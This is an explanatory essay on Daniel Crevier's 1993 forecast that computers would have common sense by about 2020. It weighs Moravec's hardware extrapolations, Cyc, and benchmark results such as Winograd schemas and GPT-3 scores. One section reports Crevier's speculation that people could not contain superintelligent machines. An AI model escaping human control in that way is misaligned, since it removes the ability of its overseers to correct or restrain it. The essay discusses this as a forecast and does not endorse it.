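# Daniel Crevier's 1993 forecast of machines with common sense by about 2020

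## The book and what it predicted

*AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993), by the Canadian engineer and entrepreneur Daniel Crevier, is a history of the attempt to build thinking machines. It closes with Crevier's forecast that computers would reason with common sense by about 2020, that machines equal to humans would follow within decades, and that people could not keep machines more intelligent than themselves at bay. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that lets a person draw obvious conclusions in unfamiliar situations. An adult knows without being taught, for example, that a bicycle cannot catch an infection. The computer programs of the early 1990s had no such knowledge.

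Crevier, born in 1947, took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974. In 1979 he founded Coreco, a company in machine vision, which gets computers to interpret images. When the book came out he was also teaching at the University of Quebec's engineering school. He therefore knew the field well, and his reputation did not depend on it, but he was not neutral. R. Michael Perry (2009), who reviewed the book for *Cryonics* magazine, notes that Crevier belonged to Alcor, an organisation that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) and a leading figure in the book, was also a member.

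The publisher's description of Crevier's *AI* lists his main sources as Minsky, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Raj Reddy and Patrick Winston, all of whom he interviewed at length. Simon and Newell had written some of the first AI programs, and Winston ran MIT's AI laboratory. The book begins in the summer of 1956, when ten young scientists met to consider whether a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. It covers the field's successes (expert systems, robots, strong chess programs) and its failures, chiefly in language and learning. The forecast takes up little of the book. In a 1993 notice, the trade magazine Publishers Weekly described the book as mainly a social history of the field and called the prediction a speculation whose implications Crevier largely set aside.

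### The forecasts that had already failed

A history of AI written in 1993 had to cover a long run of failed predictions, several of them made by people Crevier interviewed. In a 1957 talk Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". American Heritage (2001) gives the deadline as 1985, probably because Simon reprinted the essay in a 1965 book. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

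These forecasts failed, but not all were as wild as their reputation suggests. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found in the original texts that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services, some kinds of problem solving, and work that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. Simon may never have meant a human-equivalent machine, one that can do the full range of mental work a person can do. Not everyone in the field shared the founders' optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty, which meant after 2022.

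Crevier was careful with reported predictions. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, and the quotation became a standard example of AI hype. Crevier reports on page 96 that Minsky vehemently denied having said it. He adds that Shakey, the robot the article celebrated, "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

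Crevier wrote that the field's founders had "plausible reasons" to expect rapid progress, a phrase Perry quotes from the book. As Perry describes those reasons, even primitive computers did arithmetic hundreds of times faster than people and almost without error. They were also general-purpose machines, so it seemed that they ought to manage any information processing a human could do. In a passage of his preface that Muehlhauser quotes, Crevier attributes the failures to techniques that, in the 1960s and early 1970s, worked only on "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". Success with a small artificial problem did not carry over to a large real one. By the end of the 1970s, on his account, the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years earlier.

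The need for funding made the exaggeration worse. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Colin Garvey (2018) cites the firsthand account that the roboticist Hans Moravec gave in Crevier's book. Researchers made over-optimistic promises to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and delivered much less. They felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. Moravec called this a "web of increasing exaggeration". It ended when ARPA cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

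A second round began in the early 1980s, when companies started buying expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist uses in one narrow job. Crevier remembered reading about them at the time as "the next breakthrough", though he thought broad artificial intelligence might still be many years off. The showpiece was XCON, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. But keeping its rules current cost far more than anyone had planned for. In a review of Crevier's book that the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, Hilary Burton of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recalls a joke at the company that XCON had replaced 75 people and needed 150 to maintain it.

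By the end of the decade the boom was over. Moravec, reviewing Harvey Newquist's history *The Brain Makers* in 1994, called the boom one of the decade's "smaller speculative bubbles". Ambitions had shrunk as well. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

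Expert systems also showed that AI lacked common sense. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that AI programs had "no shred of common sense". A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Adding everyday facts would not have solved the problem on the computers of the day. Each new fact can interact with all the others, so the number of combinations grows explosively and becomes too large for the machine to handle.

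1993 was an odd time to publish a dated forecast. Crevier thought that AI researchers had learned "to guard against exaggerating the accuracy of their current theories", and few of them were forecasting anything so large. Muehlhauser cites a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of roughly human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on the growth of computing power. Crevier's forecast is closer to these than to Simon's or Minsky's, since he took his dates from Moravec's extrapolation of computer speed rather than from the promise of any particular program. He therefore avoided the founders' mistake of generalising from small demonstrations, but his forecast could still fail if computers became fast enough before anyone knew how to program them to have common sense.

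### The three claims

None of the reviews directly quotes the forecast in Crevier's closing chapters, so this section lacks his exact wording and page numbers. Its claims rest on what reviewers reported, and some are better supported than others.

The claim about common sense is the best attested. The Publishers Weekly notice opens by saying that Crevier "predicts that by 2020 or so" computers will have acquired the ability to reason at a commonsense level, which no machine had yet done. This is a paraphrase in a short trade notice, and neither Perry nor Burton mentions the year, but a reviewer with so little space is unlikely to have made up a date, so the year is probably right. It is less certain that Crevier made the prediction himself. According to the publisher's description, the book tells how "early in the next century researchers hope to teach" computers common sense, which it calls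 the next necessary breakthrough. Reporting researchers' hope is a good deal weaker than making a prediction. The stronger version is more likely, because Publishers Weekly had no commercial reason to inflate the claim and a publisher might well prefer vaguer wording on a jacket, but this is a judgement between two paraphrases.

The evidence that Crevier predicted human-equivalent machines within decades is thin. Perry describes him as optimistic about "the eventual goal of human-level performance and beyond". This supports the claim that he expected machines to reach human level and later exceed it, but "eventual" could mean 2040 or 2140. Perry also says that the book includes speculation about the decades to follow, but he ties no particular achievement to them. "Within decades" is best taken as the rough scale on which Crevier was thinking, rather than a prediction for a specific year.

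The claim that people could not contain superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more intelligent than any human, is the hardest to pin down. All three reviewers confirm that Crevier took the prospect seriously. Burton reports that he ends by asking whether people are creating the next species of intelligent life on Earth, and that he expected the answer to be a major concern of the twenty-first century. Publishers Weekly thought he played down the shock of meeting an intelligence greater than our own. Perry, who gives the fullest account of the last chapter, says that Crevier described several possible futures, good and bad, and declined to say which was likely, though he preferred the good one.

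A flat statement that such machines cannot be contained goes further than any of these three accounts, but it does not contradict them. Someone can believe that people could not contain a much more intelligent machine and still not know whether the result would be ruin or a golden age. The open verdict that Perry reports is about the outcome, so it is compatible with a firm view about who would be in control.

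The claims also differ in kind. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) separates timeline predictions, which put a date on a milestone, from scenarios, which say what will follow if some condition holds. Common sense by 2020 is a timeline prediction, so it counts against the forecast if the date passes without such machines. The containment claim works as a scenario, because it says that if machines become far more intelligent than people, people will not be able to restrain them. That claim can't be shown false until somebody builds such a machine.

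### What the wording leaves open

Even the best-attested claim is imprecise. "By 2020 or so" sets a deadline, so an early arrival would have counted as a success, but Publishers Weekly does not specify how much later "or so" allows. Crevier was writing about 27 years ahead, and most readers would accept an error of a tenth of that, a little under three years. The phrase therefore easily covers 2022 or 2023, but not 2030, because a forecaster who meant 2030 would have given that date.

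No reviewer reports a probability for Crevier's forecast either, so it is unclear how much a miss would count against his reasoning. It would count heavily if he thought common sense by 2020 was nearly certain, but very little if he thought it only slightly more likely than not. Other forecasters had stated their uncertainty. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he gave the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Because he gave a range, readers can tell that even its latest date was too early. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, allowed anything from five to 500 years in 1977, which is honest but almost useless for planning.

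It is unclear which computers Crevier meant. Publishers Weekly wrote of "computers" acquiring the ability, which suggests computers in general. In the publisher's description, researchers teach "their computers", which suggests laboratory machines. Ordinary computers can lag far behind those. By Moravec's figures, a ten-million-dollar supercomputer would have brain-like computing power some twenty years before an ordinary desktop computer did. A single expensive prototype in 2020 would therefore fulfil the forecast only if Crevier meant laboratory machines.

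The main difficulty in judging the forecast is that no reviewer mentions a test for common sense. People use common sense to read a story, cross a kitchen and guess what a colleague will resent, and a machine might manage one of these and fail at another. Armstrong and colleagues met the same difficulty with a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader first has to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. They advise looking for the most reasonable version of a prediction that evidence could refute, without weakening it to protect the forecaster or strengthening it to embarrass him. By that standard, a program that handles a few rehearsed examples would not fulfil Crevier's forecast, since he knew from his own history of AI how little such programs had proved. The forecast also should not be read as requiring a machine that never makes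 a foolish mistake, because no person meets that standard.

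## Computing power equal to a human brain

Crevier based his dates on a calculation in *Mind Children*, which Moravec published in 1988 while at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated how fast a computer must run to do the work of a human brain. He then extrapolated the past growth of computing power to find the date of hardware parity, when a computer would match his estimate of the brain's operations per second.

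Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system, and engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, gives the arithmetic. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals about ten times a second whether its patch of the image contains a spot, a line or some movement. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each such result. A million fibres times ten signals a second times 100 instructions is a billion instructions a second, about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

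Scaling up from the retina to the brain involved more guesswork. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which put the whole brain at ten trillion instructions a second, or 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). That was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2 and about a million times that of a desktop computer.

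The last step was to project the cost of a given amount of computing, which had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century, halving about every two years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, around 2010, and a personal computer in forty, just before 2030.

Ten years later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised the target to 100 million MIPS. He kept the figure for the retina but scaled it by volume alone. The tenfold increase should have pushed his dates back by several years, but they hardly moved because, by his count, computers had begun to improve faster. Their power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He now expected machines costing about $1,000 to have enough power in the 2020s. He used a low price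 because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person.

Moravec had previously published a much earlier date. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he judged the computers in AI laboratories to be about a million times too slow and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. They didn't, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he explained that he had been imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, and that by the end of the 1970s nobody was going to pay for one.

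### What the method gives for 1993

No reviewer reproduces a calculation by Crevier, so the following one illustrates the method and is not his own. Personal computers ran at about 10 MIPS in 1993, according to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998). The 1988 estimate for the brain is a million times higher, or about 20 doublings. The date when a personal computer would match that estimate depends on how long each doubling takes.

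| Estimate for the brain | Doublings needed | Every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS (1988) | about 20 | 2013 | 2023 | 2033 |
| 100 million MIPS (1998) | about 23 | 2016 | 2028 | 2039 |

The date depends far more on how fast computing power grows than on the estimate for the brain. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by three to seven years, while the choice between a doubling time of 12 months and one of 24 shifts it by twenty or more. A projection made in 1993 from the pace of the 1980s would have given 2023, close to Crevier's "2020 or so". The slower average pace for the whole century gives 2033.

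Moravec linked common sense to computing power, though the two are different. In *The Universal Robot* he estimated that the average computer fell short by a factor of a million in common-sense knowledge, as it did in seeing and moving. On that view, a computer would be ready for common sense at about the time it matched the brain's speed.

Moravec's timetable shows that he was still using the slower rate in 1993, when Crevier's book came out. *The Age of Robots*, which he wrote in June 1993, describes four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting a decade. He repeated the dates in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) but raised the computing power of the last generation tenfold.

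| Decade | Computing power on board | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Seeing, moving and handling objects in ordinary surroundings |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Simulating the world before acting in it |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS (1993) or 30,000,000 MIPS (1995) | Reasoning |

Much of what people mean by common sense falls in the 2020s on this timetable. A robot of that decade would keep a running simulation of its surroundings, so it could see that an action was about to go wrong and change course. Moravec placed some common sense abilities later, in the 2030s. He gives the clear example of a robot that hears water running in the bathtub, works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

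Crevier's date was therefore earlier than Moravec's 1993 forecast, by as much as twenty years if the bathtub is the test, but not earlier than Moravec's 1989 forecast. In *After Life*, Moravec thought the robot industry might have a simulator containing everyday knowledge, such as what kitchen counters usually hold and what happens when someone turns a tap, ready "perhaps by 2020". The matching year suggests that Crevier may have drawn on Moravec, although no reviewer says where he got it. Crevier's machines also had an easier task in one respect, because they were computers that could sit on a desk and did not need to see or walk, whereas Moravec's robots had to carry their computers and cope with a real kitchen.

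### Objections to the brain estimate

This arithmetic yields a date for intelligent machines only if the estimate of the brain's computing power is roughly right, computing keeps getting cheaper, and machines become intelligent once the hardware is fast enough.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose disputed the brain estimate when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He thought scientists knew too little about what the various parts of the brain do for an extrapolation from the retina to be very convincing. More radically, he suggested that conscious thought might depend on physical processes that follow exact mathematical laws but cannot be computed, in which case no number of MIPS would be enough.

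The radical objection weakens the forecast less than it seems to. Penrose also described a view he associated with the philosopher John Searle, in which a computer could reproduce everything the brain does without being conscious. On that view, he wrote, computers might outdo people "conceivably even within the forty-year period" that Moravec had set. Crevier and Moravec were forecasting what machines would be able to do, so their forecasts did not require machines to be conscious. Penrose granted that Moravec's case was not absurd for anyone who accepts that thinking is computation.

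Doubts about the number itself are harder to dismiss. Some appeared in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec and several critics, including the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and unusually regular, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. He made his own estimate from the cortex, which has about 100 million columns of about 100 neurons each. If every column connects to 1% of the others, there are 100 trillion links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10 billion MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure and a thousand times his 1988 figure.

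Moravec replied that a system can send many signals and compute little, so counting signals does not measure how much the brain computes. He admitted he did not know whether the retina was more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his own figure could be too high or too low.

Moravec had one piece of outside support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that gave it the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS at chess. This is a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed to win, a third would have sounded plausible too.

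Later research has not narrowed the range much. Joseph Carlsmith examined several methods of estimation in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He concluded that a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. Those two figures differ by a factor of a million, as much as the entire gap Moravec was trying to cross in 1988. Moravec's estimate for the brain was a reasonable guess near the low end, but it was too uncertain to support a forecast to the nearest year.

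### How far computers got

Moravec had a good answer to the common predictions in the 1990s that progress in chips was about to stop. Engineers had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres across. They warned of overheating, stray atoms and radiation that would corrupt the memory. Manufacturers solved each of these problems once there was enough money in it, often with methods that had existed in laboratories for years. Moravec expected them to do so again and thought progress might even speed up as chips began to use quantum effects.

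Crevier was right that computing power would keep growing but wrong about how. In the mid-2000s, the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped climbing because the chips ran too hot, and quantum devices did not solve the problem. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. This helps a great deal with work that can be split into parallel pieces, but much less with work that must be done step by step.

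The supercomputer forecast came true about six years early. By 2004 several machines could perform more than ten trillion operations a second, and Moravec singled out one at Virginia Tech, where engineers had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. That speed met the target he set in 1988 but was only a tenth of the one he set in 1998.

Whether home computers have matched the estimates for the brain depends on the unit of measurement. Makers of graphics cards, the add-on processors that draw a computer's images and that AI programs also use, rate them in floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699 and rated it at about 30 trillion such operations a second, three times the 1988 estimate for the brain. Its RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999,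 is rated at about 105 trillion. That just passes the 1998 estimate, which Moravec had forecast home computers would reach before 2030. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the card cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although a buyer still needed a computer to put it in.

MIPS measure instructions of every kind, and by that measure the home computer was late. AMD's Threadripper 3990X, a top-end desktop processor released in February 2020 for $3,990, has 64 cores. If each core completes four or five instructions per clock cycle, at about 3.5 billion cycles a second, the chip reaches around a million MIPS, a tenth of the target set in 1988 and a hundredth of the one set in 1998.

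The floating-point figure is the fairer one, though it favors Moravec slightly. He derived his yardstick from image processing, which repeats the same simple arithmetic across a million points. Graphics cards are built for that kind of arithmetic, and today's AI systems use it too. Real programs rarely reach a manufacturer's peak rating, but the 2020 card would have met the 1988 target even at a third of its rated speed. By Moravec's own estimates, affordable hardware matched the brain's computing power roughly when he said it would.

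### Whether ability follows speed

Moravec argued that computer speed sets the pace of AI research, though he never thought that a fast computer would become intelligent by itself. In the 1978 essay he compared AI with aviation, where inventors with weak engines struggled for decades to perfect the wing. In his view, with a strong enough engine a shingle will fly, and the refinements can come afterwards. John McCarthy, his supervisor at Stanford, believed instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs.

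By 1998 Moravec thought he had evidence that a lack of computing power had held AI back. Computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS because shrinking budgets forced researchers onto ever cheaper machines. He therefore argued that AI had not been properly tested during the thirty years in which it seemed to fail. Progress picked up once researchers had faster machines. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared at around 100 MIPS.

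Hanson objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided working on print recognition, speech recognition and chess because these problems looked limited by computer speed. They had picked problems that seemed limited by how much knowledge of the world a program had, and Hanson saw no reason to expect progress on those to track the hardware. His objection matters a great deal for Crevier's forecast because common sense is the standard example of a problem limited by knowledge.

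Moravec answered that intuition takes both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked why, if speed was the bottleneck, employers shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have the necessary power in year 20. If their employers kept only ten of them and spent all the money on computers, those ten would have it in year 14. But he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. Moravec thereby conceded a good part of Hanson's point, since the date then depends on how much there is to discover as well as on the speed of the machines.

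Later events supported part of each position, since Hanson was right that knowledge was the obstacle and Moravec was right that cheap computing would help to remove it. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, but no machine with common sense followed. Moravec could fairly say that the owners of those computers were not using them for AI. Neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions or billions of internal numbers as they process examples, eventually picked up broad everyday knowledge from huge collections of text. They needed fast hardware, but also training methods that researchers had not yet worked out in 1993 and far more digital text than existed before the web.

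The extrapolation also covers only the computing power needed to run an intelligent program. Finding or training that program can take far more, so a date based only on the power needed to run it will tend to be too early. Moravec partly saw this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computers the robots would carry, and then to copy the results into each robot. Modern AI companies work in much this way.

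Some critics have made the method sound cruder than it was. Moravec expected a supercomputer with enough power around 2010, but he suggested 2030 for the "superb intellectual capabilities" his robots would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with an imaginary Moravec who announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010.

### How much weight such forecasts deserved

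Readers in 1993 had no systematic evidence on how well people predict AI. The first large study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human abilities, reducing each to a single date. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Expertise made no visible difference, which Armstrong and Sotala attributed to a lack of feedback, since people who forecast decades ahead seldom discover their mistakes in time to learn from them.

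Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasts like Moravec's, which they called the "Moore's law hence AI" type, after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. People are fairly good at predicting the results of steady work, of which the growth of computing is about the best example, but they are bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. A forecast based on hardware is therefore sound only if the forecaster can show that no new idea is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Moravec at least argued for it, with his shingle and his reading machines. It is not clear from the reviews whether Crevier did.

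The 95 predictions behind these findings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, removed duplicates, survey averages, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that were not about general intelligence, and added a few that the compilers had missed. It published the remaining 65 as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, named after the institute that had commissioned the original collection. The median date was still 2030 on Armstrong and Sotala's way of reading the predictions. People who made public statements also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. That is a reason to discount any date in a popular book, including Crevier's.

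The 65 are also not independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The studies therefore justify wide error bars on any single date, but they can't show that forecasts from hardware did worse than the rest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still count trends in computing among the informative inputs. They also say that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, which makes one that came due in 2020 more useful than most.

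Neither AI Impacts nor Muehlhauser, who had read Crevier's book, says whether the collection includes Crevier's forecast. Its absence would mean little, since Muehlhauser found several qualifying forecasts that the compilers had missed. If the forecast is included, its entry could be misleading, because Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data*, the note that accompanied the original collection, that when someone predicted only a partial form of AI, he entered that date as the prediction for human-level AI. Common sense by 2020 would therefore be recorded as human-level AI by 2020, decades before Crevier seems to have expected it.

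## Common sense in machines by 2020, and human equivalence since

To the AI researchers of 1993, common sense meant the knowledge that people rarely state because everyone already has it, and the ability to use it. In *CYC*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1995) gave the examples that a person has to be awake to eat, that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus give another example in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. If someone sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls it out and says that "it had a hole", a child knows that the hole is in the carrot. A program of the early 1990s could not work this out unless a programmer had prepared it for that kind of question.

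Common sense differs from the facts people look up in an encyclopedia, such as the date of a battle, and from expert skill, which takes years of training. Encyclopedias leave common sense out because readers already need it to follow the entries. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell points out that the specialists who wrote the rules for expert systems relied on common sense without being aware of it, so they never put it into the programs.

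### Lenat's attempt to write it all down

Lenat decided to enter the missing knowledge by hand. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc at a research consortium that American technology companies had set up in Austin, Texas. By 1995 he and his staff had put in 100 person-years of work and written about a million statements covering 100,000 concepts.

Cyc's staff wrote each statement in formal logic so that a program could combine statements mechanically. For example, they entered about a thousand facts about jobs, such as "surgeons are doctors" and "masons are builders", and one general rule that two professions probably have nothing to do with each other unless one is a branch of the other. From these the program could conclude that surgeons are rarely masons. Without the general rule, the staff would have had to write roughly a million separate statements.

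Everyday statements have exceptions. For example, you usually can't see another person's heart, but a surgeon can during a heart operation. Cyc therefore treated each statement as true by default and filed it under one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The statement about seeing people's noses belonged to a context with enough light, while a context of total darkness could include the statement that you can't see anything. When statements conflicted, the program collected the arguments on each side and compared them. Lenat avoided numerical probabilities because his staff would have had to make most of them up.

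Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with a million handwritten statements, after which the program would gather the rest from text, starting in the mid-1990s. He thought a program could not learn much by reading until it had some common sense, because ordinary sentences are full of ambiguities that only common sense resolves. In 1995 he wrote that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high". The publisher's phrase about researchers hoping to teach computers common sense "early in the next century" fits this schedule well. If Crevier had Cyc in mind, his date of 2020 was about fifteen years more cautious.

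Cyc never reached the stage of learning freely from text. When the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned it in 1994, he found its knowledge patchy. It had information about soup coming in eight-ounce portions but none about people dying without food, according to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). The company that Lenat formed around the project found customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which wanted help finding patients for clinical studies. But that job required new medical knowledge and a new interface for the doctors, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

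This was a general problem. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), which set out a research programme for the US Defense Department, explains that questions in ordinary language never quite matched Cyc's precise symbols, so developers had to adapt the system to each use. It concludes that Cyc had not become a generally useful source of common sense and, two years before Crevier's date, calls machine common sense "an unsolved problem". Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, an essay described in its abstract as an obituary, puts the project's totals over forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

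### The forecast at the end of 2020

Whether the forecast came true depends on how strict the test of common sense is. A weak test is whether a machine scores as well as people on written common-sense questions. A strong test is whether it reliably shows common sense in situations that nobody prepared it for, including physical ones. Davis and Marcus describe a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in the glass it is about to fill. To pass the strong test, a computer would have to recognise from a description or a picture that the waiter should fetch another glass, but it would not have to carry the glass, because Crevier's forecast was about reasoning. The strong test is closer to what "common sense" means, since people need common sense most in unfamiliar situations.

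The best-known written questions are Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a challenge for AI around 2010. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun does no better than guessing. Lenat had used a similar pair in 1995, about police and demonstrators, and written that word statistics could not settle such questions.

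He was wrong about that. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history. At a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a program answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, and by November another reached 90.1%. Both used language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. Their developers then trained them further on pronoun questions.

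In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting patterns in the sentences. Some patterns are easy to see, as in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", where a program can pick the lions simply because "predators" often appears near "lions" in text. Others are subtler. If a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks "because he found them exciting", a program can match the pleasant word "exciting" with the balls because the monkey loves them.

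Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new problems. They then trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and discarded the problems that these classifiers usually answered correctly, because classifiers that simple could only have been using patterns. People scored 94.0% on the remaining problems. The best models scored from 59.4%, when trained on about 800 examples, to 79.1%, when trained on about 41,000.

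*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported OpenAI's results for GPT-3, then the most prominent language model. The table gives GPT-3's best score on each of three tests, on which guessing scores about 50%. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge. GPT-3 had no special training for these tests and saw at most a few worked examples before each question.

| Test | GPT-3 | Best earlier model, trained for the test | People |
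|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 90.1% | a few points above GPT-3 |
| WinoGrande | 77.7% | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| PIQA | 82.8% | 79.4% | over 10 points above GPT-3 |

Some of the Winograd schemas had appeared in GPT-3's training text, but OpenAI found that this made little difference to the score. OpenAI also flagged PIQA as possibly having the same problem.

On these figures, machines narrowly missed the weak test in 2020. They had almost caught up with people on the original schemas but were still nine points behind on WinoGrande. Allowing a few more years for Crevier's "or so" does not clearly make his forecast right either. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande.

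Machines were far from passing the strong test. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese will melt if you put it in the fridge, even though it did well on PIQA. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had built the Winograd challenge, reached a similar conclusion about their own test. A model could learn that small things fit into large ones well enough to work out what a pronoun refers to, but be unable to use this for anything else. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding.

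Writing in mid-2021, Mitchell thought machines still lacked common sense. In her view, a machine needs a store of knowledge and the ability to recognise a situation, predict what will happen next and use that to guide its actions. She thought this would require the basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people that infants have, and she wrote that "No one yet knows how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines." Language models of the time often learned shortcuts instead, statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

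Mitchell's description fits the systems of 2020 well and is a good reason to count Crevier's forecast as a miss, but it is less useful as a permanent standard. She observes that researchers had come to use "common sense" as an umbrella term for whatever current AI lacked, and by that definition no machine could ever have it. She also expected that researchers would have to build in an infant's basic knowledge, or something like it, but progress since then has come mostly from training larger models on more data.

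### Common sense learned from text

With enough text, a language model can pick up a great many commonsense regularities without anyone listing them, because they leave traces in almost everything people write. Hardly anyone states that parents are older than their children, but millions of stories about families are consistent with it, and a model that reflects this fact will predict the next word more accurately. Lenat had good reason to doubt that a machine could learn common sense by reading, since authors don't write down what everyone knows, and he expected that knowledge to be missing from their books.

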